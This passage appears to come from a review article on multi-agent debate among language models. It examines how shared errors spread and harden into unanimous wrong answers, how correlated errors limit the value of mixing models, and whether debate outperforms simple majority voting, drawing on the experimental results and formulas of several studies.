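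Shin makes a more general argument about the limits of debate. Suppose agents receive some evidence $E$, such as a set of scientific abstracts, and then discuss it. Let $O^t$ be everything they write in round $t$. The *mutual information* $I(E; O^t)$ measures how much a reader of those responses could learn about the evidence. Shin's theorem is that it can't increase from one round to the next:

$$I(E; O^{t+1}) \le I(E; O^t).$$

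The theorem applies when the agents share the same model, they see the evidence only once, each round depends only on the previous round and the model, and the procedure treats all agents alike. The result then follows from the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory. If a message is the only link to its source, rewriting it can't add information about that source. For example, a summary of a summary can lose more details of the original text, but it can't recover those the first summary left out.

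The inequality is sound under these conditions. Shin goes too far, however, in also claiming that information is always lost when a step merges different sets of responses into one result, as a vote count does. If the agents are equally reliable, knowing who cast each vote adds no information about the answer beyond the count itself.

Many debates don't meet the theorem's conditions. The usual prompt repeats the question in every round, so agents can reread any evidence it contains. Estornell and Liu's prompts for BoolQ repeated the passage each time. Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't cover such debates.

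Agents who only read one another can still get closer to the right answer, and Shin explicitly leaves open that debate may improve accuracy. The reasoning above doesn't rule this out, for two reasons.

One reason is that the responses from the last round aren't the agents' only link to the truth. They also have the question and everything they learned in training. Let $K$ stand for all of this and $Y$ for the right answer. Without outside help, the responses in any round satisfy

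$$I(Y; O^t) \le I(Y; K).$$

This limit stays the same from round to round, and the first answers usually fall short of it. In the planets example, suppose all three agents start with Mercury because of the figure of 88 days. One agent's round 1 response could still add that 88 days is the length of Mercury's year. That fact was available to the agent from the start, but none of the first responses included it.

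The other reason is that accuracy depends on both how much information there is and how well a procedure uses it. In the earlier example, three independent agents are each right 70% of the time. If the question has two equally likely answers, the agents' three answers together contain 0.31 bits of information about the truth, while a majority vote contains only 0.25 bits. The vote loses information, as the inequality allows, but it is still right more often than a single agent, whose answer contains 0.12 bits.

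Calculations are an even clearer case. An arithmetic problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so an agent that gets it wrong has to redo the calculation, and a debate can prompt it to do so.

Shin's experiments don't show how much the exchange between models affects accuracy. When GPT-4o judged 300 scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, a single answer was right 58.8% of the time, and a debate that ended in a majority vote was right 53.6%. With so few claims, chance could explain the gap. Shin left out a vote over independent answers because the theorem doesn't apply to it, so the results don't separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of voting.

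The main score was instead the share of statements in a response that the evidence supports. It was 0.349 for single answers and 0.006 for the majority-vote debate. The drop is so large mainly because the debate returned a verdict of about 30 characters, with almost no statements to check. The drop is therefore weak evidence about how the agents reasoned before they voted.

Shin's own method, which uses the evidence again in every round, brought the score back to 0.343. But its verdicts were right only 48.2% of the time, about ten percentage points below single answers. In this experiment, returning to the evidence made the explanations better supported but didn't make the answers more accurate.

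Debate can't reliably correct a shared error that comes from missing information. If no agent learned a fact in training and the prompt doesn't contain it, the agents can only guess, and more rounds won't help. The fact has to come from an outside source, such as a document or a search tool.

Other shared errors occur even though the agents have the knowledge to avoid them. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, it has the relevant knowledge, unless its right answers are lucky guesses. More rounds of debate could in principle bring that knowledge out. But if agents respond to each other's answers as Estornell and Liu's formula describes, debate fails here because agreement among copies of the model on the wrong answer makes each copy less likely to use what it knows.

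## How far do shared errors grow when models debate?

Researchers often say that debate "amplifies" shared errors, which can mean three different things. An error can *spread*, so that more agents hold it after the debate than before. The agents that hold it can become more *confident* in it. Or the group can *overshoot*, ending with a more extreme view than any member had at the start. For example, a group overshoots if its three agents first give a wrong diagnosis probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%, and all three end at 90%.

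One effect can occur without the others. If all the agents make an error in round 0, it can't spread to more of them, but their confidence in it can still rise, as Estornell and Liu's formula predicts. Most experiments measure how far errors spread, because that only requires counting answers.

### From a wrong majority to a unanimous error

The clearest evidence that errors spread comes from the group results of Batra and colleagues, who compared three-round debates among three copies of a model with the round-0 vote and with reflection. The table covers questions with answer options and a reference answer, on which every agent gave a readable answer. Numbers are percentages, except in the Gemma row, which gives changes in percentage points.

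| Model | Accuracy, vote → debate | Wrong unanimity, reflection → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0 → 89.2 | 6.6 → 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 → 77.8 | 11.8 → 19.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

Accuracy rose by about one point for Qwen and Gemma, and Llama's half-point gain could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers rose by 3.1 to 7.4 points. When unreadable answers were included, debate appeared to gain about three points over the vote only because more of the first answers were unreadable and counted as wrong.

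Debate can make a group more accurate and also make it unanimously wrong more often. Suppose a vote among three agents is wrong on 12 of 100 questions, mostly by two to one. If debate corrects one of these errors and persuades the lone dissenter on most of the others, the group makes fewer errors, but nearly all of them are unanimous. Something like this happened with Qwen. After debate, the majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions and all three agents agreed on the wrong answer on 9.8%, so about nine in ten group errors were unanimous. If the reflection groups were wrong equally often, about six in ten of their errors would be unanimous.

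For Qwen and Gemma, the errors reached more agents without making the group wrong more often. But Llama's accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 75.7% to 71.6%, and the rate at which its agents unanimously gave a wrong answer rose from 11.0% to 22.9%. A gain on safety questions hid this loss in its overall score.

Among groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the majority's initial answer. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the group ended right or wrong, so following the majority doesn't distinguish their successful debates from their failed ones.

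Part of the rise in wrong unanimity may come from unstable answers in the control groups, where agents reflect instead of debating. In a longer run of twelve rounds, only 14% of Llama's reflection groups stopped changing their answers after the first new round, compared with 70% of its debating groups. Agents that keep changing their answers at random will rarely all agree on the same wrong one, so this instability may account for part of Llama's 7.4-point gap. It matters less for Qwen's gap, because 80% of Qwen's reflection groups stopped changing their answers, close to the 90% in debate.

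### What three agreeing agents are worth

Batra and colleagues also measured the loss of independence as a number of effective independent voters. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one agent's score and $\rho$ the correlation between two agents' scores. The average of three such scores has variance $\sigma^2(1+2\rho)/3$, while the average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two are equal when

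$$n = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}.$$

The three agents count as three voters if their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$) and as one voter if they are always right or wrong together ($\rho = 1$). With $\rho = 0.9$, they count as $3/2.8 = 1.07$ voters.

After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. The reflection figures correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

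These figures cover only questions on which the agents disagreed in round 0. This makes the agents look more independent at the start, because when one agent is right on such a question, another is usually wrong. Both conditions used the same questions, so the comparison between them is still fair. Across all questions with a reference answer, the gap after three rounds was smaller, with debating groups worth 1.07 voters in every model and reflection groups worth 1.27 to 1.62.

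A value near 1 can also occur when the agents are mostly right. By round twelve, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous in debate, compared with about 36% in reflection. When a group always ends unanimous, its members are right or wrong together, and the formula gives 1 no matter how often they are right. A value near 1 means that agreement from the second and third agents adds almost no evidence for the first agent's answer. That answer may still be good, since an agent may have reached it by weighing three independent first answers.

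A better measure of growth in shared errors is how often the agents end up unanimously wrong. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, Qwen's agents were unanimously wrong after twelve rounds 40.0% of the time in debate and 20.9% in reflection. The other two models had larger gaps, with 56.8% in debate against 9.1% in reflection for one and 40.3% against 18.9% for the other. Each figure is based on only about 45 groups, and Qwen's margins of error overlap, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

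Debate also leaves less disagreement to warn users that an answer needs checking. Across all 600 questions in the twelve-round run, 16.4% of Qwen's reflection groups still disagreed at the end, compared with 0.7% of its debate groups.

### What a sample of failed debates can show

Another approach is to read the transcripts of failed debates. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested three debate methods on 13 datasets of text and image questions, using GPT-4o-mini and eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then sorted 100 randomly chosen failed cases by cause.

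In 65 cases, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, which the paper calls "collective delusion". In another 17, a right answer appeared during the debate but was not chosen as the final answer. In the remaining 18, either an agent gave up a right answer to agree with the others, or the discussion became repetitive or lost its format.

These numbers describe failed debates, but we can't tell from them whether debate caused the failures. Agents that share an error from the start will endorse it in the transcript, but a majority vote on their initial answers would also have been wrong.

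Shared errors can make up a larger share of debate's failures as debate gets better at settling disagreements. Suppose agents debate 100 questions. They all start with the same wrong answer on 13, disagree on 20, and all answer correctly on 67. If debate never corrects a shared error but settles 13 of the disagreements correctly, it fails on the 13 shared errors and 7 disagreements, so shared errors are 65% of its failures. If it settles 17 disagreements correctly, it fails on the same 13 shared errors but only 3 disagreements, and the share rises to 81%.

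To find out what debate contributed, the researchers would have needed the round-0 answers in the same 100 cases and the results of voting or reflection on the same questions. Their overall scores don't suggest that ordinary debate was the main cause. On the text datasets, ordinary debate was on average 0.5 to 1.3 points more accurate than a vote over five independent answers for four of the five models, and 0.2 points less accurate for the fifth.

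### A game with a provable best move

Strategic games let researchers compare how often a model chooses a move with whether the move is right. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025; first presented as *When Debate Fails*) uses Fibonacci Nim. Two players take turns removing objects from a pile, and each may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. In the positions the researchers used, exactly one move guarantees a win if the player then plays correctly.

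To estimate how often a model chose each move in a position, the researchers sampled 20 answers from it. Copies of the model then debated for three rounds. Whenever the model had chosen one move more than half the time, that move became more common after debate, whether it was right or wrong. Sampling luck probably doesn't explain this, because a move that looks popular in one small sample should on average look slightly less popular in the next.

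Oh and colleagues explain this with a simple rule for two debating agents. Let $p_t$ be the probability of a move after round $t$ and $p_0$ its probability before the debate. Then

$$p_{t+1} = p_t^2 + 2p_t(1-p_t)\,p_0.$$

The first term covers the case where both agents already choose the move. The second covers the case where they disagree, which the move wins with probability $p_0$. A move's chance of winning a disagreement therefore depends on how popular it was at the start, not on whether it is correct. A move that starts at 60% rises to 64.8%, 69.4% and 73.6% over three rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 26.4%. In the long run, the initially more popular of two moves always wins.

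The rule fits the measured rise well, but a plain vote would also favour the popular move. The first step of the rule gives exactly the result of a majority vote among three independent copies, since

$$p_0^2 + 2p_0^2(1-p_0) = p_0^3 + 3p_0^2(1-p_0).$$

For a move that starts at 60%, three rounds of debate have about the same effect as a vote among nine copies, which would choose it 73.3% of the time. The experiment shows that debate makes a model's favourite move more common than it is in single answers, but not that debate does this more than voting.

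The rule also works properly only when there are two possible moves. With three moves at 40%, 30% and 30%, it gives new probabilities that add up to 78%. It can still roughly describe a dominant move, but a good fit is weak evidence that the agents ignored one another's reasoning.

Favouring the popular move lowers accuracy in this game because the models play it badly. The study's five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, found the best move only 33% to 42% of the time when given a standard prompt to reason before each move. When a model gives the same losing move in most of its answers, both a vote and a debate will choose that move more often than a single agent does.

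### When a slight bias becomes a consensus

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) examines when a small preference in each agent turns into near-unanimity. The main experiments covered 11 models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 405B, on two tasks. In one, agents chose between the neutral symbols O and I. In the other, they assigned one of two people, such as Jane and John, to a management role and the other to a support role. After the first round, agents saw each other's choices but no reasons for them.

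Neither task has a correct answer, so a consensus on one option is a shared bias rather than a shared error. The results apply to errors only if agents treat a wrong answer they lean towards the same way they treat an arbitrary preference.

The theory comes from models of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours while heat disturbs the pattern. Let $m$ be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if every agent chooses one option to +1 if every agent chooses the other. In a simplified form,

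$$m_{t+1} = \tanh(K m_t + b), \qquad K = \frac{\lambda z}{T}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of conformity, $z$ is the number of other agents each agent sees, and $T$ is the sampling temperature. The term $b$ is the agents' own preference, also divided by the temperature. The $\tanh$ function keeps the result between −1 and +1.

The threshold is at $K = 1$. Suppose $b$ is 0.05, so that an agent alone chooses its preferred option 52.5% of the time. If $K$ is 0.5, the share choosing it settles at about 55%. If $K$ is 2, each exchange magnifies the imbalance, and after five exchanges 97% choose that option. The change at $K = 1$ is gradual in groups of the size used for debate, though it would be abrupt in an infinite population with almost no bias.

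The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Even weak preferences led to near-unanimous groups at low temperatures, but not at high ones. Okawa found the same trend in two more realistic tasks. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments, and their portfolios drifted towards American companies. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two responses was better, and came to favour responses from their own model. Below a temperature of about 0.5, the groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The investment groups earned lower returns, and the judging groups agreed less with human judges.

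Temperature is an awkward way to test the effect of debate, however, because it also changes how each agent answers alone. A model that chooses an option 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will choose it about 98% of the time at 0.1, so copies of it would agree almost every time without seeing each other's answers. To measure the effect of debate, one has to compare later rounds with the first at the same temperature. The investment and judging groups became more biased after the first round, so debate probably contributed to the bias in those tasks.

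It is less clear whether debate strengthens shared biases in the synthetic tasks. When Okawa estimated conformity from the debates, the OpenAI models had negative values, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices. According to the formula, such agents shouldn't strengthen a bias by interacting. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano produced near-unanimous groups at low temperatures, perhaps because each agent alone already gave the same answer nearly every time.

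### Confidence and overshoot

Few experiments record how confident agents are from round to round. The confidence scores in *The Cost of Consensus* couldn't have risen much, because most were already 100 out of 100 in the first answers.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) collected probabilities in every round. Three copies of a model read a list of symptoms and gave their five most likely diseases, with a probability for each. Each copy then revised its list five times, each time after seeing one other copy's previous list. Pokharel and Dantu ran each of ten cases three times per model, using Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

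If agents only averaged their views, as in DeGroot's model, no probability could rise above the highest value any agent started with. In one run with Llama, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no agent had started that high. At least one agent exceeded the highest starting value by more than 0.10 in 77% of Llama's runs, 27% of GPT-OSS's and 23% of Qwen's.

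The 0.10 margin matters because chance alone could produce the overshoots seen at a smaller one. At a margin of 0.02, all three models overshot in about 75% of runs. But each run has three first values and fifteen later ones, so if all eighteen were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be among the later ones 83% of the time.

Pokharel and Dantu found that overshoot can happen, at least with Llama, but they measured it only for the correct diagnosis, so their results don't show that it happens with shared errors. Greater confidence also didn't go with greater accuracy. Llama overshot most often, but the group's average probabilities favoured the correct disease in only 43% of Llama's runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

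The exchange may not even be the cause. To explain the overshoot, the researchers assume that each agent has a hidden *anchor*, a belief that pulls on its stated view in every round. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s list of probabilities, $x_j$ that of the agent it reads, and $b_i$ the anchor, then

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t - \alpha\,(x_i^t - x_j^t) - \beta_i\,(x_i^t - b_i).$$

The term with $\alpha$ moves the agent towards its neighbour, and the term with $\beta_i$ moves it towards its own anchor. If the anchor lies beyond all the first answers, the group can move beyond them too. But an agent with such an anchor would also move towards it if it answered again without debate. The study has no reflection control to test this.

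The anchor is also well supported for only one language model, Llama. The researchers fitted the equation to two runs of a case and used it to predict the changes in the third. For Llama, the equation explained 44% of the variation, against about 5% for simpler averaging models. It did no better than the averaging models for Qwen, and much worse for GPT-OSS.

Okawa's investment task could in principle also reveal overshoot, since the American share of a portfolio can end up higher than any agent first chose. But the reported bias is an average over the agents, which can rise just because the less biased agents move toward the more biased ones. Whether debate makes agents more confident in an error they all share therefore remains largely untested.

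### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one model can share errors, and using different models helps only if their errors differ before the debate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' errors using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

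More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. In the 71-model collection, when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement on errors was about 5 points higher, compared with about 2 points when both models had the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

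Part of this trend may come from the questions. An accurate model mainly misses questions with a very plausible wrong option, and other accurate models will tend to choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models that all give the right answer will also seem to share an error. The random baseline is too low because wrong options are rarely equally plausible.

Models that all get a question wrong don't always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread evenly from about 23%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. Models can therefore enter a debate with different answers even when all of them are wrong.

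In a more recent test, models agreed on their errors more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but that is weak evidence of what the models know, because 15 models guessing at random would do as well if the questions had four options.

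*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expressed such overlap as a number of effective votes. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, without seeing one another's answers. For nine voters the formula becomes $9/(1+8\rho)$, so at the measured correlation of $\rho = 0.391$ the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as fewer than 2.6.

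All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. But the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most of those people didn't choose. The models' errors may be less correlated on questions with a clear answer.

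At Kohli's correlation, three different models would be equivalent to 1.68 independent voters. Across all questions, the copies of a model in Batra and colleagues' reflection groups were equivalent to 1.27 to 1.62. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but mixing models seems to help only modestly, even before the models read one another's answers.

Mixing models also had limited effects in debate itself. Okawa found that groups of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek reached a weaker biased consensus than groups of three copies of one model, though the bias didn't disappear. In the experiments of Li, Duan and colleagues, mixed groups of small models averaged 72.9% with ordinary debate on three text datasets. The best groups of copies had the same average, and the worst averaged 63.6%. Mixing therefore protected against choosing a weak model but didn't improve on choosing the best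 one.

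## Does debate do harm on average, or is it neutral or helpful?

The answer depends heavily on what debate is compared with. In one experiment from *Debate or Vote*, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated for five rounds. They scored higher than a single copy on all seven tasks, but lower than a plain vote without debate on six of them. The first comparison suggests that debate helps, and the second that it does harm. *Debate or Vote* argues instead that the exchange has no effect on average and that the vote produces the gains.

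### Why the average effect could be zero

Their theory describes an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The chance that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total count. Each answer the agent reads, including its own from the previous round, adds one to the matching count.

Suppose an agent starts with a count of 4 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it has an 80% chance of being right. It then reads five answers. If four of them are right, the counts become 8 and 2 and the chance stays at 80%. If all five are right, it rises to 90%, and if only three are right, it falls to 70%.

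More generally, let $A$ be the agent's total count, $p$ its chance of being right, $n$ the number of answers it reads and $c$ the number of those that are right. Its new chance is

$$p' = \frac{pA + c}{A + n}.$$

If all the agents have the same chance $p$, the expected value of $c$ is $np$, and so

$$E[p'] = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p.$$

An agent's belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. A gambler's money is another example, if every bet is fair.

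A vote can do much better than this. If five independent agents each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

$$0.8^5 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.942.$$

The majority vote scores 14 points higher than a single agent, while the expected belief stays at 80% however long the agents debate. The researchers conclude that essentially all of the gain comes from the vote.

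They also prove that a vote with enough voters will almost certainly be right if the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is below one half. But their general guarantee needs many voters. For example, if four options have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, it applies only to groups of more than 100.

When a wrong answer is the most likely one, voting makes the group even more likely to choose it. With two options and a 30% chance that each agent is right, a vote among five independent agents is right only 16% of the time. The expected belief in the right answer would again stay at 30% during debate.

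In this model, debate can change the accuracy of a vote even though it leaves each agent's expected belief the same. All five agents read the same answers, so an unrepresentative set shifts all of them in the same direction. With starting counts of 4 and 1, the vote is right 94.2% of the time before debate, 92.0% after one exchange and 91.2% after two. If each agent instead has a 30% chance of being right, with the same total count of five, one exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 16.3% to 18.7%. Voting helps when agents are usually right and hurts when they are usually wrong, and debate slightly weakens both effects.

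The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true of identical agents that all read one another. In a mixed group, individual beliefs can move. Suppose three agents each have a total count of five, and one has a 90% chance of being right while the other two have 60%. After one exchange, the strong agent's expected chance falls to about 82% and the weak agents' rises to about 64%, but the average stays at 70%.

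The model leaves out the agents' reasons. Each answer, right or wrong, adds one to a count, however good the argument for it. The conclusion that debate is neutral on average follows from this assumption, so the theorem can't show that arguments have no effect in real debates.

As evidence, the researchers report that the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round on most tasks. This is weak evidence, because accuracy would stay flat under almost any theory once the agents had agreed and stopped changing their answers. In a more direct test, the researchers ran the next round of a debate on formal logic five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points in all six comparisons, but the test covered only one task, with 126 questions.

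### The evidence of harm

The same paper contains some of the largest losses from debate. The table gives percentages for a single copy of a small model, a vote on five first answers, and five copies after five rounds of debate. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and in HH-RLHF it picks which of two responses people preferred.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B alone | Vote | Debate | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Vote | Debate |
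|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 67.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 83.3 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 78.0 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 74.6 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 47.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 70.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.7 |

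The comparison favours debate on compute, because five rounds of debate use thirty responses per question and the vote uses five.

On arithmetic, Qwen's debate scored 32 points below the vote and 14 below a single copy. The vote's 99% is high but plausible. If no two agents give the same wrong answer, two right answers out of five are enough to win, and five independent agents, each right 81.4% of the time, would give at least two right answers 99.5% of the time.

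This loss shows that the counting model describes Qwen poorly on this task, though it doesn't disprove the theorem. The counting model predicts that the average agent will stay near 81%, but the average fell to 54.0% after one round of debate and 49.4% after five. Most of the loss came in the first round, and the paper's flat line begins only after that. GSM8K shows a similar drop, from 87.1% for a single copy to 77.4% after one round and 72.9% after five. On medicine, HellaSwag and CommonSenseQA, the average after one round was within two points of a single copy's score, as the theory predicts.

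Formatting failures may explain part of the drop. Each response had to end with the final answer in curly brackets, and the researchers limited responses to 512 tokens. An agent that checks five calculations could reach the limit before it gives an answer. The paper doesn't report how many responses were cut off or unreadable. A similar limit caused most of an apparent loss of accuracy in *The Cost of Consensus*.

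Other results suggest a formatting problem too. When each Qwen agent read fewer of the other responses, the group still scored 79.0% on arithmetic after five rounds. A single copy of the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, well below the 7-billion-parameter version, yet a vote among its copies scored 94.3%. With three GPT-4 agents, arithmetic accuracy fell only from 99.7% in the vote to 98.3% after three rounds. Debate may still have damaged Qwen's reasoning, because longer prompts could also have confused the smaller model.

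Formatting can also make debate look helpful. The researchers scored Qwen on GSM8K a second time, using Du and colleagues' rule for extracting answers. Under that rule, a single agent scored 66.2%, the vote 67.0% and a two-round debate 75.3%. With clearly marked final answers, the same methods scored 87.1%, 94.0% and 88.7%. Whether debate or the vote scored higher therefore depended on the rule, and some of the early gains from debate may have come from answers that were easier to read.

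On the five multiple-choice tasks, Qwen averaged 69.1% with the vote and 68.6% after five rounds of debate, so nearly all of its loss came from the two tasks that require written calculations. Llama's average on the multiple-choice tasks fell from 66.1% to 62.1%, with drops of 6 to 8 points on medicine, HellaSwag and CommonSenseQA. Those drops are the better evidence in this table that debate itself can do harm.

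In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with two commercial models. They compared a single answer, a vote on seven answers, and a two-round debate among three agents that ended in a vote. The level 5 set is related to MATH-500 but harder, and GSM-Symbolic is a variant of GSM8K designed to make memorised answers less useful.

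| Test | Model | Alone | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0 | 86.4 | 74.8 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| MATH level 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| MATH level 5 | GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.4 | 91.2 | 88.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic | GPT-4.1-mini | 94.4 | 94.8 | 93.2 |

Debate scored below the vote in four of the six comparisons and above it in one, while using more than twice as many tokens. Most of the gaps are small. The loss on MATH-500 is large but may be unreliable. GPT-4.1-mini scored lower on that set than on one that contains only the hardest problems, so the scoring may have missed some right answers.

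### The evidence that debate helps

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, present the best-controlled evidence of a gain. Two different models had to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The researchers tried three kinds of debate:

- In *competitive* debate, each side defends an assigned answer before a judge.
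- In *consensus-seeking* debate, which resembles the procedure of Du and colleagues, the agents try to agree.
- In *collaborative* debate, the agents have to quote their evidence exactly, look for weaknesses in their own claims and add points the other agent missed. A judge then decides.

The next table gives average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 gives more weight to finding mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. When there is a judge, it is the same model as the first debater.

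| Debaters | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Consensus-seeking debate raised scores a little when the two models were about equally good at the task. With the much weaker Mistral model as a partner, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by four points and left Llama's unchanged. Collaborative debate scored higher, but still below GPT-4o-mini alone when the partner was Mistral.

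Extra compute doesn't explain the advantage of collaborative debate in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Debate scored higher than a vote among 14 answers from a single model, which used about the same number of tokens. It also scored higher than a vote among up to 28 answers drawn from both models.

Using F2 probably makes the gain look larger. If half the responses contain a mistake, a system that flags every response scores 83.3 without judging any of them. In a separate single run, collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama raised F2 by about four points but the more balanced F1 by only about 1.4, so some of the gain may come from flagging more responses. On GSM8K, where a vote among copies of Qwen2.5-7B was already right 90–91% of the time, collaborative debate gave no improvement.

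*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* reports much larger gains on logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either, and the agents have to work out who is who. The groups consisted mostly of small commercial models such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles they solved from 17.3% to 69.3%, and the share of eight-character puzzles from 3.3% to 36.0%.

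The baseline here, the group's vote before the debate, was unusually poor. The average agent alone solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles, twice the vote's score, probably because weaker agents outvoted stronger ones. The average agent's score also rose during the debate, to 77.1%. A supervising model broke ties in the final vote, but that can't explain the improvement in individual answers.

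The exchange, or the extra attempts that came with it, clearly helped these agents. But the study has no reflection control and no vote with the same amount of compute, and it does not compare these scores with those of the strongest agent working alone. The researchers conclude that the strongest participant limits what a group can achieve, so a user might have done as well by asking that model alone.

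*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) found that debate raised accuracy on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. It tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. The smaller version was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of the full DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger. One model answered first and the other checked its reasoning. If they disagreed, they exchanged up to two more messages. When the DeepSeek-R1 version answered first, accuracy rose from 78.03% for its first answers to 87.45% for the final answers. When Qwen3-32B answered first, accuracy rose from 84.16% to 89.41%.

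Accuracy rose most on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. On these, it rose by 12.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.8 for Qwen3. On the easiest questions, where both models started above 90%, it rose by 4.0 and 2.5 points. When the models disagreed, debate changed wrong first answers to right ones far more often than the reverse.

These results don't fit the counting model well. If the two models had merely averaged their beliefs, the final answers should have been right about 81% of the time, midway between the two starting scores, but they were right about 88% of the time. However, the second model could also work through the problem itself with a long chain of reasoning, as well as react to an answer.

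Vamosi and Forkert compared debate only with the first answers. They didn't test reflection or a vote, or match the compute. A vote could have produced a similar gain. If three answers were each right 78.03% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right 87.6% of the time, almost exactly DeepSeek-R1's score after debate. Copies of a model share errors, so a real vote would probably score lower, but the study doesn't show by how much.

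### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, and the result can also depend on whose answer is counted. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), both agents in two-model debates were more accurate than single models in 19 of 21 settings, but both were more accurate than they had been after self-reflection in only 9. A stronger judge then chose the final answer, which was more accurate than self-reflection in 20 settings.

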